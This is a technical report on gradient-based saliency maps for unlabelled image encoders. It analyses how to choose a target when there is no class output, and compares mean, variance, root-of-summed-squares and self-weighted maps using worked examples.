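# Gradient saliency maps for learned representations: adapting Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad when there is no class output

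## What does a saliency map explain, and what is missing when the output is a representation?

A saliency map gives each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, a score for how strongly a neural network's output depends on it. Shown as a heat map over the image, the scores help people check, for example, whether a network that labels an image "gazelle" responded to the animal or to the grass behind it. The common methods for computing these maps were developed for classifiers, which return one score for each class on a fixed list. Each map explains one of those class scores. An encoder instead returns a vector of perhaps two thousand numbers, its representation of the image, which other software then sorts into clusters or feeds to a small classifier. These numbers don't have labels as class scores do, so anyone computing a map from gradients must first decide which number to explain.

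### The gradient of a class score

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. In image networks this function has often been the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $\max(a, 0)$ for an input $a$, so positive values pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed when a saliency map is computed.

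Take one number $s(x)$ that the network computes from an input $x$. Its gradient with respect to the input is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input feature. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, a set of university lecture slides, describe each derivative as the sensitivity of the output to a small change in one feature:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{s(x + \epsilon e_i) - s(x)}{\epsilon},$$

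where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind most network training, computes all of these derivatives together by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. At a weighted sum it multiplies by the same weights in the reverse direction. At a ReLU it lets the gradient through if the unit's input was positive on the way forward, and puts in zero otherwise. So for a given image the ReLUs act like switches in a fixed pattern, and a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is exactly linear in some small neighbourhood of that image (unless a unit's input happens to sit right at zero).

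Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a map. They began with a model where the answer is obvious. If the score of class $c$ is linear in the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient of $S_c$ at $I_0$. The gradient takes over the role of the weights. A colour image has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three:

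$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} |w_{ijk}|,$$

with $k$ running over red, green and blue. This is the plain gradient map.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that taking the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign, gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign, although both are balls.

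Some evidence suggests that the plain map carries information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used it to start a segmentation procedure and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where it had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network on class labels alone, with no information about location. The map measures only sensitivity to small changes, which, as Covert and Lee point out, need not match the effect of removing a feature altogether. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off at that input.

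### One backward pass through an encoder

The encoder is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ with $n$ features and returns the representation $h = f(x)$, a vector with $D$ entries called latent dimensions. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, $D$ is 2,048, and $n$ is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Each latent dimension has its own gradient with respect to the input. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the $D \times n$ Jacobian $J$, with entries $J_{di} = \partial f_d / \partial x_i$. To first order, the Jacobian fully describes how the representation responds to the image, since a small change $\delta$ in the input moves the representation by roughly $J\delta$. A saliency map needs one number per input feature, but the Jacobian has $D$. In the ResNet-50 example, that is 2,048 numbers per input feature and about 308 million in total.

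One way to get from the matrix to a map is to weight the latent dimensions and add them up. Choose a vector $v$ with $D$ entries, hold it fixed, and define the target

$$t(x) = v^T f(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} v_d f_d(x).$$

The target is a single number, so it has an ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla_x t = J^T v = \sum_{d=1}^{D} v_d \nabla f_d(x).$$

Here $v$ is the seed vector, which the user supplies at the output to start the backward pass. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) also treats the product of a vector and a Jacobian as the gradient of a scalar function built from the two.

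Nobody has to build $J$ to compute it. The Jacobian of an encoder with $L$ layers is a product of layer Jacobians, $J = J_L \cdots J_1$, so

$$J^T v = J_1^T\bigl(J_2^T(\cdots (J_L^T v))\bigr).$$

If we evaluate the product from the innermost bracket outwards, each step multiplies one vector by one layer's transposed Jacobian. As *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) notes, a single forward and backward evaluation is enough. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) estimates that this takes about twice as much computation as running the original function, assuming each layer takes roughly as much computation backwards as forwards. The map takes one backward pass whether the encoder has 2,048 latent dimensions or one. Computing the full Jacobian this way takes far more computation because it needs a separate backward pass for each latent dimension, with a seed vector that is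 1 in that dimension and 0 elsewhere.

Nonlinear targets fit the same scheme. If $\varphi(h)$ is any differentiable number computed from the representation, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the input as $J^T \nabla \varphi(h)$, so the seed vector is $\nabla \varphi(h)$. Every plain gradient of an encoder therefore has the form $J^T v$, where the encoder and the image determine $J$ but not $v$.

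### What the label contributes

Most classifiers contain an encoder. Cut off the last layer, and what remains turns an image into a representation. When the last layer is linear, it computes the score of class $c$ as

$$s_c(x) = w_c^T f(x) + b_c.$$

The bias $b_c$ does not depend on the image and drops out of the derivative, which leaves

$$\nabla_x s_c = J^T w_c.$$

The gradient used in the class map of Simonyan and colleagues is therefore a special case of $J^T v$ in which the seed vector $v$ is the class's weight vector.

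A small example shows how much depends on that vector. Take an input with two features and an encoder with two latent dimensions, $h_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0)$ and $h_2 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$. At $x = (2, 1)$ both units are active, the representation is $(3, 1)$, and the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A class with weights $(1, 1)$ has the gradient $(2, 0)$, so its map marks only the first feature. A class with weights $(1, -1)$ has the gradient $(0, 2)$, so its map marks only the second. The two maps don't overlap, even though the encoder and the input are the same. Both are correct, because they explain different classes. But someone who has only the encoder, with no classes, has no reason to prefer either map.

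Training a classifier on labelled images produces a weight vector for "gazelle", which defines a direction in the latent space along which the gazelle score rises. The label provides both this direction and its name.

Some choice remains even then. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities, $P_c = \exp(s_c) / \sum_k \exp(s_k)$, and differentiating the probability instead of the score gives the seed vector $P_c\,(w_c - \sum_k P_k w_k)$, which mixes in the weights of every other class. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores when they generated images typical of a class, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the medical example of a model that outputs a cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask for a map of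 either risk, or of the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. All three requests make sense because the doctor knows what each output means.

Crabbé and van der Schaar observe that when an encoder is trained without labels, the axes of its latent space match no quantity the user knows, so there is no principled way to choose which component to explain. Simonyan and colleagues mention an earlier group that faced the same difficulty after training a network without labels, and needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron that responded to a particular class.

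Explaining a single latent dimension, such as dimension 17, does not help much, because its map depends on the choice of latent coordinates. Suppose we multiply the representation by an invertible matrix $R$ and adjust the last layer to compensate, replacing each $w_c$ with $R^{-T} w_c$. The classifier behaves exactly as before, and the class map stays the same, since $(RJ)^T R^{-T} w_c = J^T w_c$, but the map of dimension 17 will in general change.

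### How encoders learn without labels

Developers who train encoders without labels make the training signal out of the images themselves. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, presented SimCLR, which alters every image twice at random, by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The network then has to match the two altered views of one photograph among the views of all the others in the batch. A small extra network, the projection head, turns each representation $h$ into a shorter vector $z$, and for a matching pair $(i, j)$ training reduces the loss

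$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when views of the same photograph point in similar directions and views of different photographs do not. After training, Chen and colleagues throw the projection head away and keep $h$. SwAV, from Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, avoids comparing images pair by pair. It compares each view with a set of learned vectors, the prototypes, and records the match as a code; the network then has to predict the code of one view from the other view. A further constraint spreads the codes of a batch evenly over the prototypes, since otherwise every image could end up with the same code.

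Neither SimCLR nor SwAV provides an obvious target for a saliency map. The SimCLR loss for one image depends on its partner view and on the other images in the batch. The SwAV prototypes resemble the weight vectors of classes, but these classes have no names. One can still build a target from the training objective. *HiLRP* (2026) does this for vision transformers by starting its backward pass from the similarity between the representations of an image and its mirror image. Other targets are also possible.

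Representations learned without labels probably still contain a usable direction for a class such as "gazelle". Caron and colleagues report that a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels using frozen ResNet-50 representations reaches 70.0% accuracy with SimCLR and 75.3% with SwAV, against 76.5% for a network trained with labels throughout. But finding the direction requires labels, and the resulting map explains the gazelle score of the added classifier, which is only one of many possible uses of the representation. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) studies encoders whose contrastive training uses labels, which makes class-specific explanations available again.

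### Why people want maps of encoders

Often there is no classifier to explain. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a masking method of the same name, gives the example of an analyst who runs a standard clustering algorithm on the representations of unlabelled images and cannot tell which image features led to a given group. It also presents saliency maps as a way to compare encoders. Encoders are usually compared by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on their representations, but two encoders can score about the same while relying on different parts of the image.

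In the SimCLR paper, Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to share a distribution of colours, and that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. A network could therefore solve the matching task using colour and learn little about objects, which is a reason to inspect what the network responds to. Chen and colleagues use this shortcut to explain why colour distortion matters so much in training. In their tests, raising the distortion from an eighth of the default strength to full strength increased the accuracy of a linear classifier from 59.6% to 63.2%. A saliency map would not expose this shortcut directly, because it shows where an encoder is sensitive but not which property of those pixels is responsible. It could at least show whether the sensitive region lies on the object.

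Besides the plain gradient, two existing gradient methods recur in this work. Guided Backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input. Both methods change only how the gradient is computed. Springenberg and colleagues differentiate a single neuron that the user has picked, and Smilkov and colleagues differentiate a class score. To use either method on an encoder, someone still has to choose what to differentiate.

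## What happens when the gradients of all latent dimensions are averaged?

The simplest choice is to give every latent dimension the same weight. Wickstrøm and colleagues did this when they needed gradient methods to compare with RELAX, their masking method. They take the gradient of each latent dimension with respect to the image and average the results:

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla f_d(x).$$

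They call this averaging the most straightforward and intuitive way to explain a representation with gradients. Their versions of Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad start from the same average, so its problems matter for those methods too.

### One backward pass for the average

Because differentiation is linear, averaging the gradients of all $D$ latent dimensions gives the gradient of the representation's mean activation, $\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} f_d(x)$. A single backward pass can therefore compute the whole map as $J^T v$, with every entry of the seed vector $v$ set to $1/D$. Crabbé and van der Schaar also combine the latent dimensions into a single number, their self-weighted target, but with unequal weights.

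The map therefore shows which pixels raise or lower the mean activation, and it's not obvious that this is useful. Wickstrøm and colleagues assume that the entries of the representation are outputs of ReLU units and so never negative. In that case the mean activation measures how strongly the encoder responds overall. If every entry grows by 10%, the mean activation also grows by 10%, but the angle between the old and new representations is zero. RELAX compares representations by the cosine of that angle, which its developers chose partly because it ignores magnitude. Their gradient baseline responds to magnitude as well as direction, so the two methods explain somewhat different things.

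Some encoders make the problem worse. Layer normalisation, a common last step in transformers, subtracts from each latent dimension the average over all of them and divides by their standard deviation. The mean activation is then zero for every image, and the mean-gradient map is zero at every pixel. In practice the layer usually multiplies each latent dimension by a learned gain afterwards, which brings the map back, but only to the extent that the gains differ. (This case is worked out here, not in the RELAX paper.)

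### An input that matters and scores zero

An encoder small enough to check by hand shows what else can go wrong. The example and its numbers are worked out here. Two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, pass through one ReLU unit each, giving $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1.5$. The encoder then computes

$$h_1 = a_1 - a_2, \qquad h_2 = -a_1 + 2a_2,$$

so the representation is $(0.5, 1)$. Both ReLUs are active, and the Jacobian is

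$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are the gradients of the two latent dimensions, and their mean is $(0, 0.5)$. The mean-gradient map gives $x_1$ a score of zero, although both latent dimensions depend on it. Raising $x_1$ increases $h_1$ and decreases $h_2$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel in the average.

The cancellation also occurs for larger changes. If we lower $x_1$ from 2 to 1, the representation moves from $(0.5, 1)$ to $(-0.5, 2)$, a distance of about 1.41, while the mean activation stays at 0.75. Taking the absolute value of the finished map doesn't help, because the absolute value of zero is zero. A final ReLU on each latent dimension wouldn't help either, because both entries are positive at the original input and the ReLUs would let both gradients through unchanged.

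*AtP* (2024), which describes a method for finding the components of a language model responsible for a behaviour, offers a way to measure this. Its cancellation ratio compares the size of a sum with the sum of the sizes. The paper adds up effects over many prompts, but the same formula works over latent dimensions:

$$1 - \frac{\bigl|\sum_d J_{di}\bigr|}{\sum_d |J_{di}|}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that positive and negative derivatives cancel completely, and 0 means that they all have the same sign. In the example, the ratio is 1 for $x_1$ and $2/3$ for $x_2$. *AtP* reports that effects often cancel across prompts, so it takes their absolute values before averaging.

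Cancellation could be severe in an encoder of realistic size. As a rough model, if the 2,048 derivatives at a pixel were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, their average would typically be about 45 times smaller than a single derivative, since $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$, and the cancellation ratio would be around 0.98. Trained encoders may show less cancellation, because many latent dimensions may respond to the same object in the same direction. But where positive and negative derivatives nearly balance, the pixel's score depends on a small difference between two large totals. Wickstrøm and colleagues show a photograph of two objects for which the mean-gradient map concentrates on the gap between them. Cancellation on the objects could produce this, but one image isn't enough to establish the cause.

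### The same distances with a different map

Flipping the sign of $h_2$ in the example changes the representation to $(0.5, -1)$ and the second gradient to $(1, -2)$. The mean-gradient map changes from $(0, 0.5)$ to $(1, -1.5)$, so the first input no longer scores zero and the second input's score changes sign.

Flipping the sign of one latent dimension doesn't affect most uses of the representation. The distances and angles between representations stay the same, so distance-based clustering finds the same clusters. A linear classifier can compensate for the flip by changing the sign of one weight.

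A sign flip is one example of multiplying the representation by an orthogonal matrix, a matrix $R$ with $R^T R = I$. Such matrices rotate or reflect the latent space without changing any length or angle, which amounts to choosing new axes. Writing $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of $D$ ones, the mean-gradient map after the change is

$$(RJ)^T \frac{\mathbf{1}}{D} = J^T\Bigl(\frac{R^T\mathbf{1}}{D}\Bigr).$$

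With a suitable $R$, the vector $R^T\mathbf{1}$ can point in any direction whatsoever. Every linear target is thus, up to a constant factor, the mean activation in some set of axes. If a classifier has a weight vector for "gazelle", there are axes in which the mean-gradient map is the gazelle map, and others in which it is the map of a different class. Giving every latent dimension equal weight looks neutral, but it picks out one direction in the latent space, and the choice of axes determines which one. (This result is also worked out here.)

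The objection has less force if training fixes the axes, but contrastive training, as used in SimCLR, does not do so by itself. *CCAR* (2026) points out that if a loss depends only on inner products between representations, rotating the output of the best encoder gives another encoder that is equally good. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) shows that, under its assumptions about how the data arise, an encoder that minimises the contrastive loss recovers the underlying factors of the data only up to an orthogonal transformation. *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles* (2024) concludes that, under its own assumptions, pairs of encoders satisfy $f_1(x) = R f_2(x)$ for some orthogonal $R$. Two such encoders would give the same distance between any two inputs but could still have very different mean-gradient maps.

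In SimCLR, however, the loss acts on the output of the projection head, not on $h$. Whether $h$ can also be rotated without changing the loss depends on the layers around it. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the simplest case, a network of two linear layers, in which the second layer can undo any rotation of the first layer's output. A ReLU between the layers prevents this, because rotating before the ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating after it.

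*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes privileged when something in the architecture, such as an activation function, makes them special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes this status to activation functions that act on each coordinate separately. There is some evidence that different networks arrive at similar axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gradually rotates one trained network's axes towards a random orientation while comparing it with another, and finds that the original axes match better than chance across a range of architectures and training data.

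The axes aren't arbitrary for a ResNet-50 encoder whose representation comes from ReLU units, but that doesn't justify the average. Features can match the axes better than chance without matching them closely, and *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that features often fail to line up with the axes even when the axes are privileged. Even if they did line up, and three latent dimensions responded to grass and one to the gazelle, equal weights would count the grass three times just because of how the encoder happened to divide up its dimensions.

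### Averages, absolute values and variances

Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, studied more systematically how to combine the maps from different latent dimensions. They treat each dimension as a separate output, compute a map for it, and then combine the maps. Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, list this work among the few methods for explaining vector representations directly.

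Bertolini and colleagues also compute gradients with respect to a hidden layer instead of the input image. A convolutional layer holds many channels, each a small grid of values, so the derivatives of one latent dimension form one grid per channel. They combine these grids across channels, then combine the resulting maps across latent dimensions and enlarge the result to the size of the image. For both combinations, they consider the mean, the mean of the absolute values and the variance.

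They illustrate the weakness of the mean with two sets of values, $\{-1, 1, 0, 0\}$ and $\{0, 0, 0, 0\}$. Both have a mean of zero, although the first contains two strong effects. The mean absolute value avoids this problem because it is zero only if every value is zero. But for the same reason it tends to give almost every pixel a nonzero score, and they want sparse maps, in which few pixels score highly.

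They propose using the variance instead. For $\{-1, 1, 0, 0\}$ it is $2/3$, so the strong effects show up. For $\{1, 1, 1, 0\}$ it is only $1/4$, although the mean is $3/4$. The variance is high where a pixel's gradients differ across latent dimensions and low where they are similar, even if they are all large. This is odd for a saliency map, since a pixel that raised every latent dimension by the same large amount would score zero.

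Their argument for sparsity starts by rescaling the values at a pixel to lie between 0 and 1. A number in that range is never smaller than its square, so $E[X^2] \le E[X]$, where $E$ is the mean over latent dimensions. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}[X] = E[X^2] - E[X]^2 \le E[X]\,(1 - E[X]) \le E[X].$$

With no negative values left, $E[X]$ is also the mean absolute value, so the variance can't exceed it. This shows that the variance gives smaller scores, but not that its maps are sparser, since dividing a whole map by ten would also shrink the scores without changing its sparsity. The maps that Bertolini and colleagues display are better evidence. They rescale each finished map to the range from 0 to 1 and use its average value to measure sparsity, with lower averages meaning sparser maps. In these examples, the variance map is sparser than the mean-absolute map at every layer.

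Their practical advice depends on the purpose:

- To find the features that dominate a representation, use the mean absolute value across channels and the variance across latent dimensions, or the reverse.
- To find features that the representation leaves out, use the mean absolute value for both. A low score then means that hardly any latent dimension responds.
- To connect the maps to a later task, such as a classifier built on the representation, the mean may be useful for both, because it keeps the signs.
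- Using the variance for both often gives a map that is too sparse.

The advice on missing features seems the soundest, since absolute values can't cancel. The case for the mean needs qualifying, because a linear classifier's map can't be recovered from the averaged gradients. That map is $\sum_d w_d \nabla f_d(x)$, so each gradient has to be multiplied by its weight before the gradients are summed.

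### Which combinations survive a change of axes?

We can now put each combination through the same test as the mean. There is also a fourth candidate, the square root of the summed squares:

$$Q_i = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} J_{di}^2}.$$

This is the length of column $i$ of the Jacobian. After a change of axes the column $J e_i$ becomes $R J e_i$, where $e_i$ again has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and its squared length is

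$$\|R J e_i\|^2 = e_i^T J^T R^T R J e_i = e_i^T J^T J e_i = \|J e_i\|^2.$$

The matrix $R$ drops out, so $Q_i$ is the same for any choice of orthogonal axes. This is because a small change $\epsilon$ in feature $i$ moves the representation a distance of about $|\epsilon|\,Q_i$, and distances don't depend on the axes. This derivation and the comparison below are original to this report.

The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example encoder for three sets of axes. The last column uses the coordinates $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$, which rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The variance uses $D$ as the divisor.

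| Combination | Original axes | Sign of $h_2$ flipped | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0.5) | (1, −1.5) | (−0.71, 1.41) |
| Mean absolute value | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | (0.71, 1.41) |
| Variance | (1, 2.25) | (0, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Root of summed squares | (1.41, 2.24) | (1.41, 2.24) | (1.41, 2.24) |

The sign flip leaves the mean absolute value unchanged, but the rotation can change it. For a given $Q_i$, the mean ranges from $Q_i/D$, when feature $i$ affects a single latent dimension, to $Q_i/\sqrt{D}$, when it affects all of them equally. With 2,048 latent dimensions, two pixels that move the representation equally far can differ by a factor of up to about 45 in this map.

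The variance fails both tests. After the sign flip it gives $x_1$ a score of zero, the very problem that it was supposed to cure. After the rotation the two inputs tie, so the variance map is less sparse than the mean-absolute map, and its advantage in sparsity depends on the axes too. A simple identity connects it to the mean:

$$\frac{Q_i^2}{D} = \mathrm{Var}_i + \mathrm{Mean}_i^2.$$

The left side does not depend on the axes, so choosing new axes only moves the total between the two terms on the right. When cancellation reduces the squared mean, the variance increases by the same amount. This is the exact sense in which the variance is somewhat complementary to the mean, as Bertolini and colleagues describe it.

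Dependence on the axes is a problem when someone reads the map as an explanation of the whole representation, but not when the aim is to compare individual dimensions. Bertolini and colleagues also use the variance to measure whether different latent dimensions respond to different parts of an image. This measure has to change with the axes because it describes the individual dimensions.

Researchers already use the square root of summed squares for other networks with several outputs. *Poppy* (2026) applies it to models that estimate the orientation of surfaces in a photograph. For each pair of input and output pixels, it forms a 3×3 matrix of the derivatives of the three orientation components with respect to the three colour values, and uses the square root of the sum of the squared entries as the sensitivity. By the argument above, rotating the coordinate system for the surface directions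 would not change this value.

The drawback is that the exact map requires all $D$ gradients, as do the mean absolute value and the variance, and in general no single seed vector gives $Q_i$ for all pixels. We can estimate $Q_i$ with far less computation by drawing the entries of a seed vector $v$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected square of $(J^T v)_i$ is then exactly $Q_i^2$. Averaging the squares over 50 such backward passes gives $Q_i^2$ with a standard error of 20%, or roughly 10% for $Q_i$, using about a fortieth of the passes required for the exact map with ResNet-50.

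Even this map depends on the scale of the latent dimensions. If we multiply $h_1$ in the example by 10, the scores change from $(1.41, 2.24)$ to about $(10.0, 10.2)$, and the two inputs look almost equally important. The map should change if the representation is used by a clustering algorithm that relies on distances, because $h_1$ now dominates every distance. But the change is a fault if we train an unregularised linear classifier on the representation, since the classifier would learn a weight for $h_1$ that is 10 times smaller and make the same predictions as before.

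## Can a reference point or a direction take the place of the missing class?

Without a class output, there are no class weights to supply the seed vector. Several groups have instead taken it from the input's own representation, from examples that share an attribute, or from a second input, and each choice changes what the map explains.

### The input as its own reference point

Crabbé and van der Schaar begin with an unusual way to explain a classifier, which is to compute a map for every class, multiply each map by that class's predicted probability, and add the results. If the importance method is linear in the function it explains, as the plain gradient is, a single map of the weighted sum of outputs gives the same result. They then do the same for an encoder, with latent dimensions in place of classes and the entries of the representation in place of probabilities.

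This gives the self-weighted target for an input $x$:

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = f(x)^T f(\tilde{x}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x)\, f_d(\tilde{x}).$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ varies and $f(x)$ stays fixed. The gradient at $\tilde{x} = x$ is $J^T h$, so the seed vector is the representation itself.

The entries of a representation are not probabilities, so using them as weights needs justification. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that an inactive ReLU unit has the value zero and drops out of the sum, while a strongly active unit counts for more. This argument is reasonable for an encoder that ends in ReLU units, but less convincing when latent dimensions can be negative, because zero may then be in the middle of a dimension's range.

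In the two-unit encoder from the previous section, the representation at $x = (2, 1.5)$ is $(0.5, 1)$ and the self-weighted gradient is

$$J^T h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first input no longer scores zero, and flipping the sign of $h_2$ leaves the gradient at $(-0.5, 1.5)$. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the same for every orthogonal matrix $R$. Since $R^T R = I$,

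$$(R f(x))^T (R f(\tilde{x})) = f(x)^T R^T R f(\tilde{x}) = f(x)^T f(\tilde{x}).$$

The change of axes doesn't alter the target function, so it can't alter any map computed from that function alone. The proof doesn't cover rescaling. Multiplying $h_1$ by 10 changes the example's scores to $(49, -48)$, which reverses both signs.

They also prove a completeness property. Some importance methods produce scores that add up to the value of the target minus a constant baseline. Since $g_x(x) = f(x)^T f(x)$, the scores $b_i$ from such a method satisfy

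$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0.$$

One such method is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$ to $x$ and multiplies the average by $x - \bar{x}$. With a baseline of zero, the example's two inputs get scores of $-1$ and $2.25$, which add up to $1.25$, the squared length of $(0.5, 1)$. The plain gradient is not complete in this sense, since its scores add up to 1, a total with no particular meaning.

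The plain gradient of the self-weighted target has a simpler description, though, since by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x)\|^2 = J^T f(x).$$

So the map shows which pixels make the representation longer or shorter. (A programmer who forgets to hold $f(x)$ fixed therefore gets the same map multiplied by two.) Crabbé and van der Schaar have the broader aim of scoring how much each feature matters in assigning the representation. The map gives a score of zero to a pixel that turns the representation towards a completely different part of the latent space without changing its length to first order.

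This can happen in the example encoder. At $x = (1.5, 1)$ the representation is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and raising $x_1$ moves it in the direction $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the representation. The self-weighted gradient is $(0, 0.5)$, with the zero belonging to $x_1$. The cancellation that affected the mean-gradient map can therefore still occur, but it now depends on the representation and not on the choice of axes.

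### A blank map for normalised encoders

Many encoders divide the representation by its length, or the software that uses them does so before comparing two representations. The normalised representation $u(x) = f(x)/\|f(x)\|$ always has length 1, so half its squared length is always $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The gradient of a constant is zero, so the self-weighted map of a normalised encoder is blank for every image.

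Using the cosine similarity with an unnormalised encoder leads to the same result. The cosine between $f(\tilde{x})$ and the fixed $f(x)$ reaches its maximum of 1 at $\tilde{x} = x$, and a differentiable function has zero gradient at an interior maximum. For two different vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_a \cos(a, b) = \frac{1}{\|a\|}\left(\frac{b}{\|b\|} - \cos\theta\, \frac{a}{\|a\|}\right),$$

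which has length $\sin\theta / \|a\|$ and vanishes when the vectors point the same way. Researchers who study training know this gradient well. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) shows that a step that raises the cosine moves a vector only along the part of the other vector perpendicular to it. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) notes that the inner product of a normalised vector with itself is constant and gives the encoder no gradient.

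Layer normalisation without learned gains also causes the problem, because it fixes the length of the representation at $\sqrt{D}$. The failure may be hard to notice because rounding errors will usually leave tiny nonzero values, and software that stretches each map to the full colour range would display those errors as a picture.

Integrated Gradients gets around the problem by differentiating along a path from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to $x$, where the representation differs from $f(x)$ and the gradient is generally not zero. For a normalised encoder, its scores add up to $1 - \cos(f(x), f(\bar{x}))$, which is how far the baseline falls short of perfect similarity. The map depends on the baseline. For example, if the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in $x$ scores zero because $x_i - \bar{x}_i = 0$.

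RELAX doesn't differentiate at all. Wickstrøm and colleagues cover random parts of the image with a mask $M$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and compute the score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ as

$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_M\bigl[\cos(h, \bar{h})\, M_{ij}\bigr],$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the representation of the masked image. A pixel scores highly if the representation stays similar when the mask leaves that pixel visible. The masks change large parts of the image, so the cosine falls well below 1, and its flat maximum at $x$ does no harm.

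This takes many more evaluations than a gradient does. Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks per image and say this keeps a score's estimation error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. Their own bound, $N \ge -\ln(\delta/2)/(2t^2)$ for an error of $t$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, requires about 26,500 masks for that guarantee. With 3,000 masks, it guarantees an error below roughly 0.03 with the same probability, although the actual error may be smaller.

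Second derivatives also work, and they lead back to a map from the previous section. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. A small change $\delta$ in the input moves $u$ by about $J_u\delta$, where $J_u$ is the Jacobian of the normalised encoder, so the cosine falls by

$$1 - \cos\bigl(f(x), f(x + \delta)\bigr) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\|J_u \delta\|^2.$$

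If only feature $i$ changes, the size of the drop depends on the squared length of column $i$ of $J_u$. That length is the root of summed squares, computed after normalisation. In the example encoder at $x = (2, 1.5)$, the length is 1.2 for $x_1$ and 1.6 for $x_2$, although the gradient of the cosine is zero for both. These lengths seem to be the most natural local map for a normalised encoder, since they measure how fast the representation turns as each pixel changes and need neither a baseline nor a mask. They can be estimated with the random seed vectors described earlier.

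### Treating the norm as a constant

*HiLRP* (September 2026) instead uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from an output score and redistributes it backward layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The shares at every layer are meant to add up to the original score. For an encoder without labels, the score is the cosine similarity between $h$ and $h'$, the representations of an image $x$ and its mirror image $x'$. *HiLRP* detaches the denominator, so the backward pass treats $\|h\|\,\|h'\|$ as a constant.

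The stated reason is slightly different from the zero gradient. Making $h$ 1% longer does not change its cosine with $h'$, and therefore

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} h_d\, \frac{\partial \cos(h, h')}{\partial h_d} = 0.$$

The terms of this sum are activations times gradients, which is how *HiLRP* measures relevance. If the norm were not detached, the total relevance would be zero for any two views, even when the individual terms are not. Detaching it treats the denominator as a constant, so the total equals the cosine itself, as the method requires. This also fixes the case of identical views, where every term would otherwise be zero.

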